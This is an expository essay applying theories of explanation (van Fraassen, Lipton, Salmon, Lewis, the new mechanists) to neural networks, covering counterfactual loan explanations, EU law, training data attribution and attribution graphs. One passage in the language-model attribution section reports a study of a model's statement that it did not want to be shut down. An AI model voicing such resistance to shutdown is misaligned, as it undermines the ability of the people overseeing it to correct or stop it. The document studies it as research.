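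Van Fraassen could reply that a sensible applicant wants facts that the network used. That is surely right, but then we need an account of what it means for a network to use a fact, and the theory of questions doesn't supply one. The theory is better at explaining how to choose among true explanations than what makes them explanations.

Peter Lipton's 1990 essay "Contrastive Explanation" went further, using the contrast to select which cause to cite. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, Lipton said, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. Suppose the bank approved the refused applicant's neighbour, who has savings but no high income. The difference between them is savings. If the bank approved the applicant's cousin, who has a high income but no savings, the difference is income. The reason to give for the same refusal therefore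 depends on whom the applicant is compared with.

Lipton's rule can't settle the original case, though. Our approved applicant has both income and savings, and everyone the bank refuses has neither, so the applicant differs in both from any refused person we choose.

### The nearest input with a different output

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people the contrast directly. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "if you had had savings, you would have got the loan". The software needs to run the network but doesn't have to reveal its parameters. Given a network f, an input x and a desired output y′, it looks for a new input x′ by solving

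$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and the second measures how far the new input is from the old one. The weight λ sets how much the first term matters relative to the second. In practice, the software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For example, suppose income and savings in the loan network can take any value from 0 to 1, the target score is 1, and distance is the sum of the changes. If the refused applicant's income and savings rise to a total of t, the score and the distance are both t, so the software minimises λ(t − 1)² + t. For λ above 0.5, the minimum is at t = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 this gives 0.5, which is just too low because the bank requires a score above 0.5. With λ = 1.1 it gives about 0.55, and the bank approves.

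Any split of the 0.55 between income and savings gives an equally near input. If we measured distance in a straight line instead, the nearest input would have equal increases in both. So the way the software measures distance determines whether the applicant hears "raise either one" or "raise both a little". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, so that a change of one year and a change of one euro don't count the same.

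With the original yes-or-no facts, the results are simpler:

| Applicant | Smallest changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| Refused, with neither income nor savings | Add income, or add savings |
| Approved, with both | Remove income and savings together |

The refused applicant has two equally near answers, and a letter that gives only one is true but omits the other option. For the approved applicant, no single change reverses the decision. If we counted something as a cause only when removing it alone would change the output, neither income nor savings would count as a cause of the approval, which is hard to believe.

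This is the reverse of what we found with sufficient subsets. The refused applicant had one minimal sufficient subset, income and savings together, and the approved applicant had two, each a single feature. To reverse an output, a change must alter at least one feature in every sufficient subset, because any subset left unchanged would still determine the output.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have argued that we have no reason to trust what tools for explaining networks report, so the tools need explaining too, and so on without end. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies the smallest change to the input that reverses the output, under a stated measure of distance, even though the network remains opaque. Buijsman is right that the change reverses the output, since one forward pass on the altered input confirms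 it. Confirming that no smaller change would do so is harder, and may take a great many runs on a large network.

A more practical worry is that the lender chooses which true explanation to give. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described a talk on this problem by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg. A company that has refused someone a loan has little reason to reveal how the applicant could get a different result with minimal effort. It can choose among many methods that give conflicting explanations of the same output, each faithful by some definition. Von Luxburg concluded that a legal right to an explanation misses the point when the two sides' interests conflict. Her conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals, because a regulator could require the lender to report all the nearest ones under a fixed measure of distance. In the loan example, the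 bank would then have to mention both income and savings.

### Why this token rather than that one

For a language model, a contrast between two tokens is the difference between their scores, which determines their relative odds regardless of the other tokens' scores.

Contrastive attribution divides the difference between two tokens' scores among the words of the prompt. Suppose the word "boat" adds 1 to the third token's score and 3 to the first's. Then "boat" contributes +1 if we ask only what raised the third token's score, but −2 if we ask what favoured the third token over the first. An engineer who saw only the first number might keep a word that was making the third token less likely.

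In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with ordinary mistakes. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, on four standard tests of following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and programming. The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so their outputs were not random. In each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then traced the difference between the two tokens' scores back to the prompt. Their method works backwards through the layers and gives each value a share of that difference, based on the value's size and how strongly the difference responds to it.

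In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers asked why it chose the comma rather than "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against the comma, and it did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller one. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four tests.

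But the method applied to only a minority of failures, from 17% on the agent test to 41% in mathematics. The main obstacle was finding an alternative token that would put the answer back on track, as Tan and colleagues required. They found none for 37% to 68% of failures, depending on the test. This matters on van Fraassen's theory because the question "Why this token rather than the right one?" presupposes that there was a right one at that point. When an answer goes wrong gradually, or the model is too weak to recover, there may be no such token, in which case the question doesn't arise. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead.

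Even when the question arose, many failures in mathematics remained unexplained. One model worked out that 1.0175<sup>20</sup> was about 1.4, then wrote the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Knowing which words mattered doesn't tell us how the model got the power wrong.

There is better evidence that the highlighted words affected the output. In all 60 test cases, hiding the highest-ranked tokens, 1.7 on average, stopped the model from preferring the wrong token. Whether a highlighted prompt explains the mistake is more a matter of opinion. Two researchers who classified the same cases agreed on this only 47% to 71% of the time before discussing their criteria. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming failures.

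### What explanations do for the people who read them

If an explanation is an answer to somebody's question, we can test it by seeing what that person can do afterwards. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve a goal. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

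One goal of an explanation is to help people predict what the model will do. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal gave people explanations from five methods and then asked them to predict a model's outputs, either on new inputs or after a change to an input they had seen. Only a few combinations of method and task clearly helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them, so a bank would learn little about whether its letters work by asking customers if they are satisfied with them.

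Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Those who could see how a two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no more likely to follow its estimates when these were good, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

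Knowing when to rely on a model is a different skill from predicting it. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But in maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check.

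These results are consistent if explanations help mainly by making an answer easier to verify. A highlighted route through a maze does this, but a counterfactual about a loan shows what the score depended on without giving a loan officer any way to check whether the applicant will repay.

Some of the evidence on reliance is weaker than it looks. Hullman points out that researchers often count accepting any wrong answer as "overreliance". But a person who correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than they are should accept its answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. A fair test would compare people's choices with the best they could have made given what they knew at the time.

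### What the law says a person is owed

European courts have had to decide which question an explanation should answer. In the Austrian mobile phone case, the court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value the formula gave each factor. The company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check this information.

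The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment set a different standard, holding that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, so the formula on the expert's list would not be enough by itself. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

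In van Fraassen's terms, the relevance relation covers facts that would help the person challenge the result. The word "actually" also requires the explanation to be true, which mattered in this case. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the phone operator had turned her down based on Dun & Bradstreet's assessment. The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of any such difference.

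A true statement about equal weighting can mislead. In the loan network, income and savings have equal weights in both hidden units. An applicant who learned only this might think that each is worth half of what the bank requires, when either alone is enough.

The court suggested a counterfactual explanation but left the Austrian judges to decide whether it would be sufficient. One counterfactual probably isn't enough, because the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. Someone told "with savings, you would have been approved" can't tell that income mattered too or that the postcode did not. "With either income or savings, you would have been approved, wherever you live" covers savings, income and postcode.

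A company that cites trade secrets to withhold information still has to show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides. This partly answers von Luxburg's worry, because someone other than the lender can then compare the explanation with the system.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, a score itself counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid the right by having an employee sign off on the result.

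Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further, since it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone and that the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

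The date from which this right applies is not entirely clear. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and testing bodies were not ready, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But the text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is not in that chapter. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026.

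A lender could argue otherwise, because the postponed sections include the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that leaves its scoring network unchanged might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still require one whenever the score effectively decides the loan.

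## Tracing the causes back to the training data: Salmon and Lewis, 1984 to 1986

Van Fraassen's theory of questions left open what makes a fact explanatory. In the 1980s, Salmon and David Lewis answered that a fact belongs in an explanation if it tells us how the outcome was caused, though they had different theories of causation. The causes of a network's output include both the run that produced it and the training that produced the parameters.

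### Processes that carry marks

By 1984 Salmon no longer believed that statistics alone could explain anything. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he prefers showing how an event fits into "a causal nexus" to showing that it was to be expected, which was Hempel's usual aim.

Salmon's causal-mechanical model describes this nexus in terms of processes and interactions. A causal process is something physical that can carry a mark. If we scuff a baseball, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process. If we change its shape at one point by putting something in the light, the change disappears as soon as the shadow moves on. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both are left with dents.

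To explain an event, we trace some of the processes and interactions that led to it. Salmon called this the etiological side of an explanation. The constitutive side describes the processes and interactions that make up the event. For a loan approval, the etiological side might start with the past loans in the training data and end with a clerk entering the applicant's file. The constitutive side would describe the electrical activity in the bank's computer as it calculated the applicant's score.

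The model handles the flagpole well. Light travels past the pole to the ground, so the pole helps explain the shadow, and no process runs from the shadow back to the pole. The model is worse at excluding irrelevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that Christopher Hitchcock raised in 1995. A cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, and the ball passes on some of each when it hits another ball. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum explains how the second ball moves.

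The postcode in the loan network is like the chalk. The computer fetches the postcode from memory, multiplies it by a weight of zero and adds the result to the total. An unbroken physical process therefore runs from the postcode in the file to the score, although any other postcode would give the same score. Salmon could exclude the postcode on statistical grounds, since income screens it off, but then causal processes would not determine which facts are relevant.

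### Whether a forward pass is a causal process

Erasmus and colleagues apply Salmon's model to the system that grades mammograms. They treat the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. These labels seem to be reversed, because signals travel and can carry changes to the units, where they meet and combine. Swapping the labels is easy, but some critics deny that a network contains causes at all.

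Páez calls such causal talk "purely analogical", because numbers pass through a network, and numbers are not physical things that can carry a mark. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but Páez thinks they don't help, since we could not match them to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. Páez also cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program uses different physical parts of the machine.

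In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a network, like other software, is an abstract object, a specification that many machines can carry out. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so Buijsman compares explanations of outputs with explanations in mathematics, where one fact can depend on another without being its effect. A network's output depends on its input in this way, and the function it computes depends on the training data.

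Mathematical dependence often runs in both directions. Counterfactual explanations, for example, work back from an output to an input. This makes it hard to say why the input explains the output and not the reverse. Buijsman answers that any machine running the network must have the input before it can calculate the output. This is sensible, but it means that the direction of the explanation comes from the causal order of events in a machine.

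We might want to explain either a mathematical truth or an event. It is a mathematical truth that the loan function gives 1 for the values (1, 1, 1). This truth has no date or causes, and Buijsman's account suits it well. The bank's approval of a particular applicant last Tuesday is an event. It had causes, such as what the clerk typed, and it is what the applicant wants explained.

Rounding produced the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, whereas the mathematical function has only one answer, so they also count against a purely mathematical account. Ordinary rounding is neither a bug nor a hardware fault, which makes it a counterexample to Buijsman's claim that a machine and the abstract network will agree as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

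Páez's worry about matching circuits to calculations is overstated. Engineers can read a unit's value from a computer's memory, replace it with another value and see how the output changes. They couldn't do this if nobody knew which physical states stood for which numbers. Durán is right that the physical details vary from run to run, which is a reason to describe the causes in terms of units and weights. It doesn't show that there are no causes. The encyclopedia gives the example of a frost that raises the price of oranges. The new price doesn't depend on whether people pay by cash or by cheque, so an economist leaves that out.

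Salmon's model has trouble with such explanations in any field. Woodward points out that physicists explain the behaviour of a gas without following any single molecule, and asks how much detail they could omit before Salmon would say they were no longer describing a mechanism. The same question arises for a network with billions of parameters. A forward pass on a real machine is a causal process, but Salmon's model gives no way to decide which parts of it to mention.

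### Giving information about a causal history

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), required much less of an explanation. He thought that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash might result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has causes of its own. Someone who says that the tyre was "the" cause and someone who blames the driver's upbringing are interested in different parts of the same history, and don't really disagree about what happened.

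No one could state the whole causal history of an event, so every explanation is partial, and some are also very general. An explanation can even consist of ruling out a cause. If a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, being told it was "just coincidence" informs us that no plot was involved. Likewise, "your postcode had nothing to do with it" gives an applicant explanatory information without naming a cause.

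Lewis also thought that explanation needed no special theory of context like van Fraassen's, because any description, not just an explanation, can be false, too short, badly organised, out of date or about the wrong thing.

In Lewis's theory, one event depends on another if, without the second, the first would not have happened or would have been much less probable. An event's causes are all the events that lead to it through a chain of such dependence. A word in a prompt can therefore be a cause of a sampled token even though the token also depended on a random draw.

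Our applicant's approval doesn't depend directly on either the income or the savings, but it does depend on the first hidden unit having a value of 2. If that value had been 1 and the second unit had stayed at 1, the score would have been 0. The first unit was 2 only because the applicant had both an income and savings. So one chain leads from the income to the approval and another from the savings, which makes both of them causes, as most people would expect.

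Lewis's rule identifies the right causes in the first case, but it admits too many for an applicant with a high income and no savings. The second unit is 0 because the applicant has no savings. If it had been 1 and the first unit had stayed at 1, the score would have been 0 and the bank would have refused the loan. By Lewis's rule, then, the lack of savings helped to cause the approval. This is hard to accept, since savings never count against anyone at this bank.

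### How an example influences an output

The causal history of an output includes training as well as the input, because training determined the network's parameters. To find out whether a training example mattered, we could delete it, train the network again and compare the outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the two outputs. Training a large model even once is expensive, so researchers usually estimate this difference instead.

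The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe it as a first-order approximation. It calculates the effect of giving an example very slightly less weight in training, then assumes that the effect grows in proportion until the weight reaches zero. If m is the output we are interested in, the estimated effect of removing example k is

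$$m(\theta_{-k}) - m(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k,$$

where:

- θ stands for the trained parameters, and θ<sub>−k</sub> for those we would get by training without example k;
- N is the number of training examples;
- ∇m shows how the output changes as each parameter changes;
- ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the loss on example k, which measures the network's error on it, and ∇ℓ<sub>k</sub> shows how this loss changes as each parameter changes;
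- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves around the trained parameters.

Training on an example moves the parameters towards values that reduce its loss. Without the example, they move the other way, along ∇ℓ<sub>k</sub>. The inverse of H determines how far they move in each direction. The other examples keep them from moving far in directions where the loss curves steeply, but they can move a long way where it is nearly flat.

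For example, suppose a smaller bank's model has only one parameter, w, the score it gives to everyone with savings. The bank trains w on ten past borrowers, of whom eight repaid (y = 1) and two defaulted (y = 0). The loss for each is ½(w − y)², and the average loss is lowest at w = 0.8. The output is w, so ∇m is 1, and H is also 1. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇ℓ<sub>k</sub> is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Removing that borrower should therefore raise the score by about 0.8/10 = 0.08.

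| Borrowers removed | Score according to the estimates | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One who defaulted | 0.88 | 0.889 |
| One who repaid | 0.78 | 0.778 |
| Six who repaid | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The estimates are good for removing one borrower but poor for removing six, where the table adds up six separate effects. If this bank also requires a score above 0.5, removing any single past loan would not have changed the approval, but removing six of the eight repaid loans would have led to a refusal. Asking which past customer was responsible for the decision is like asking whether the income or the savings was responsible, because in both cases several facts were jointly enough and none was necessary.

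### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The formula's derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for deep learning. A deep network's loss can have many low points and long flat stretches. In a flat direction the curvature is close to zero, so its inverse is enormous or doesn't exist. To avoid this, researchers add a small constant to the curvature, and the estimates then depend partly on the constant they choose.

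Samyadeep Basu and colleagues tested influence functions in 2020 and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also varied a great deal from one test input to another. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often differ from the results of retraining, but closely match the effect of adjusting the finished network to give one example less weight while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were.

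This is useful to a developer looking for mislabelled examples, but less useful for a causal history in Lewis's sense, which depends on what the output would have been if the example had not been in the training data.

Even that question may not have a single answer. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data can produce two different networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore ask how removing an example would change the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs. Suppose that every run with a certain document gives the third token a probability of 0.09, but without the document, half the runs give it 0.01 and half give it 0.17. The average is 0.09 either way, so comparing only averages would show no influence. In a small experiment, they found a training example whose removal changed the average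 prediction only modestly but made the predictions much less consistent from run to run.

A distribution over possible networks doesn't fully explain the output of the one network that a company deployed. To explain that output, we can treat the random choices as fixed and follow the training run step by step, calculating how a slightly lower weight on one example would have changed each later step. This method, called unrolled differentiation, tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate it when training lasts long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This may explain why influence functions work as often as they do.

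### Attribution for language models

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian that took much less computation. One of the outputs they studied was a statement that the model did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts mostly just shared phrases with the output. For the largest model, the texts were closer to the output in theme, with subjects such as survival and AI systems that have human emotions.

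Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation required. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a compressed record of each training example's gradient (∇ℓ<sub>k</sub> in the formula) instead of recalculating it for every query. In a test with 233,000 training examples, this cut the time for 1,000 queries from 211 seconds to seven. The paper also applies the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training that uses far less text than the first.

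Searching for matching text is faster still. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. This can reveal that a model is repeating its training data. But a matching document may not have influenced the answer, since the model might have produced a common phrase without it. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any phrase with it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between matching and influence, and gives causal influence as the goal of training data attribution.

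The most direct way to check an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether the original output becomes less likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports this check for 20, 50 or 100 removed examples, but only for four pieces of text. Another design, which needs less computation, is to train many small models on random parts of the data and compare their outputs with those the attributions predict. Li and colleagues use this design for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

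Other tests check whether a method can find the documents that contain a fact the model has stated. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that varies one property of the training text at a time, such as how often it repeats a fact or how much distracting material it contains. Both repetition and distractors make attribution less accurate. The two kinds of test can also give different results when a fact is repeated. If a thousand documents give Feynman's birthplace, each of them supports the answer, but removing any one would hardly change it.

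### Why an early version of Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a fault in the training data. The investigation began with the model's activations and used two other language models, one trained to describe activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from those words.

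In one conversation, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model produced any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

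They inferred from this that the model had picked up on slight and misleading cues about the user's native language. The tool often gets details wrong, and its output could in principle include things that the activations don't contain. But it would not have kept naming the right language if it had been naming languages at random.

They also tested the most obvious cue by replacing "vodka" with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, so the language of its reply didn't depend on that word. The test covered one word in one prompt and didn't identify which cues mattered.

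The early references to the user's language suggested that someone might have translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, based only on traces of Russian origin in the prompt. The researchers later found training pairs that fitted this description. This is good evidence because they had predicted this kind of fault before they found it.

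Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe training the model again without the faulty pairs, so they have not directly shown that removing the pairs would have stopped it from switching languages. Other training data might have had a similar effect, such as real conversations in which people wrote in imperfect English and got replies in their native language. A convincing test would repeat the training without the faulty pairs, ideally with the same starting parameters and the remaining examples in the same order, and then try the same prompts.

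If the faulty pairs were responsible, they explain why these early versions tended to switch languages. They only partly explain why one user got a reply in Russian, which also depended on the wording of the prompt and perhaps on random draws. Removing any one pair would probably have made little difference, so there may be no particular pair that caused the reply. By Lewis's standard, the researchers still explained the reply, because they gave information about its causal history. The user could not have found this out alone, because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

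## Describing the mechanism inside the network: the new mechanists, from 2000

Salmon thought explaining an event means tracing the causal processes behind it, but he had no way to decide which parts of a process to mention. Around 2000, several philosophers of biology and neuroscience, now known as the new mechanists, suggested that an explanation should describe the parts that work together to produce the event and what each one does.

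### Parts, activities and organisation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism in a 2000 paper as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour. The entities include the two cells' membranes, small sacs of a chemical messenger, and receptors. The sacs release the messenger, which drifts across the gap between the cells and binds to the receptors. Organisation matters because the signal would fail if the receptors were somewhere else or the steps came in a different order. The explanation doesn't need a law, so it avoids the dispute over whether biology has laws.

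Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* describes how such explanations can fall short. Some leave a gap by naming a step without explaining it, such as saying that a brain region "encodes" a memory without saying what happens there. Others describe how a thing could work rather than how it does. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predict the shape of a nerve impulse from how easily sodium and potassium cross the cell's membrane at each moment. But they did not know what made the membrane more or less permeable. Craver argues that the equations did not explain these changes, and that biologists could explain them only after discovering the channels that let sodium and potassium through.

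Craver also proposed a test of whether something is part of a mechanism. Altering a part changes what the mechanism does, and activating the mechanism changes the part. The sound of a heartbeat fails this test because muffling it would not affect blood flow.

The loan network is easy to describe in these terms. The first hidden unit counts how many of two assets, income and savings, the applicant has. The second detects whether the applicant has more than one, and the output subtracts the second unit's value from the first's. For our applicant, the first unit's value is 2, the second's is 1, and the score is 1. This description is complete, and it rightly leaves out the postcode, which fails Craver's test because changing it never changes the score.

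### What a mechanistic account of a network has to include

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the mechanists' definition to AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Williams and colleagues agree with the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook that these researchers are looking for mechanisms in the same sense as biologists. Kästner and Crook also want them to combine many kinds of experiment, as biologists do, instead of relying on one tool at a time. Marcin Rabiza, another philosopher, describes the work as dividing the network into functional parts, locating them, and showing how they produce the output together.

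*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace an unbroken causal chain to the output, and make predictions that could turn out false. The first condition excludes the software that draws a token, so in the three-token example, a mechanistic explanation can cover the third token's probability of 0.090 but not the draw of 0.93 that selected it.

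Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of the forward pass amounts to a proof that this input gives this output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. They want a simpler description that still agrees with the network at every step. They call a description "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the network's intermediate activations as well as its final outputs.

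### More concepts than units

Each hidden unit in the loan network has one clear function, but a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. This makes a language model's units poor candidates for the parts of a mechanism. Researchers suspect that units respond this way because language models represent more concepts than they have units, which is called superposition.

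A layer with two units can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two directions. To detect a concept, a later unit measures how far the two activations point in that concept's direction, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The results depend on how many concepts are present:

| Concepts present | Measurements | After ReLU |
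|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This arrangement lets two units represent three concepts when few of them are present at once, but it fails when all three are present. It suits language because any one sentence involves very few of the things people write about. But either unit by itself responds to all three concepts, so the useful parts here are the directions, which researchers call features.

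Researchers don't know a large model's features in advance. To find them, they train a second network to imitate part of the first. The second network has a very large number of units, but only a few may be active at a time, so each tends to represent something people can recognise. Researchers still have to guess what each unit represents, mostly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

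### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, presents the best-known method for explaining a single output in terms of features. The method produces attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contributed to one another and to the next token. The researchers applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

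Such models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position, using units much like those in the loan network. The method replaces only the MLPs.

The replacement is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer, and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

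$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here x<sup>ℓ</sup> stands for the model's activations at layer ℓ, a<sup>ℓ</sup> for the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> for the imitation of the MLP's output. The W's are weights that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU turns any number below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training brings the imitation close to the real output while penalizing the activation of many features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and on average 88 were active at each token.

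Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They had kept only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

To explain an output, the researchers need a model that produces it, so they make two corrections for each prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position, as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one) and some scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same scores as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match,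 so it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

Fixing the attention patterns also makes the arithmetic simple, because each feature now affects later features in direct proportion to its activation. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where a<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the total strength of the direct connections between the two. The edges into a feature add up to the total that the feature receives before its threshold applies.

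We can draw the same graph for the loan network. For our applicant, income and savings each have an edge of 1 to the first unit and 1 to the second. The first unit has an edge of 2 to the score and the second an edge of −1, which add up to 1. Every edge from the postcode is 0.

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The software ignores the signs of the edges and rescales those into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry in

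$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots,$$

where M covers direct connections, M² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. The usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

In the loan network, the first unit has two-thirds of the units' direct influence on the score and the second has one-third. If we pruned the second, the graph would still show why the score was above 0.5, and so why the loan was approved, but it wouldn't show why the score was 1 rather than 2. Pruning is therefore a problem only if we want to explain the exact score.

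### How a model completed an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token for this model, so the question is why that token scored so highly.

The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that favour tokens with that word's first letter in the right place, such as tokens that begin with D for "Digital". These letter features then activate features that favour "DAG" as a whole. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N that begins one, also raise the score of "DAG".

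Ameisen and colleagues simplified this picture by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the diagram shows them as one box. To check the result, they reversed the activations of one box at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that favour tokens beginning with "DA", as expected from the graph.

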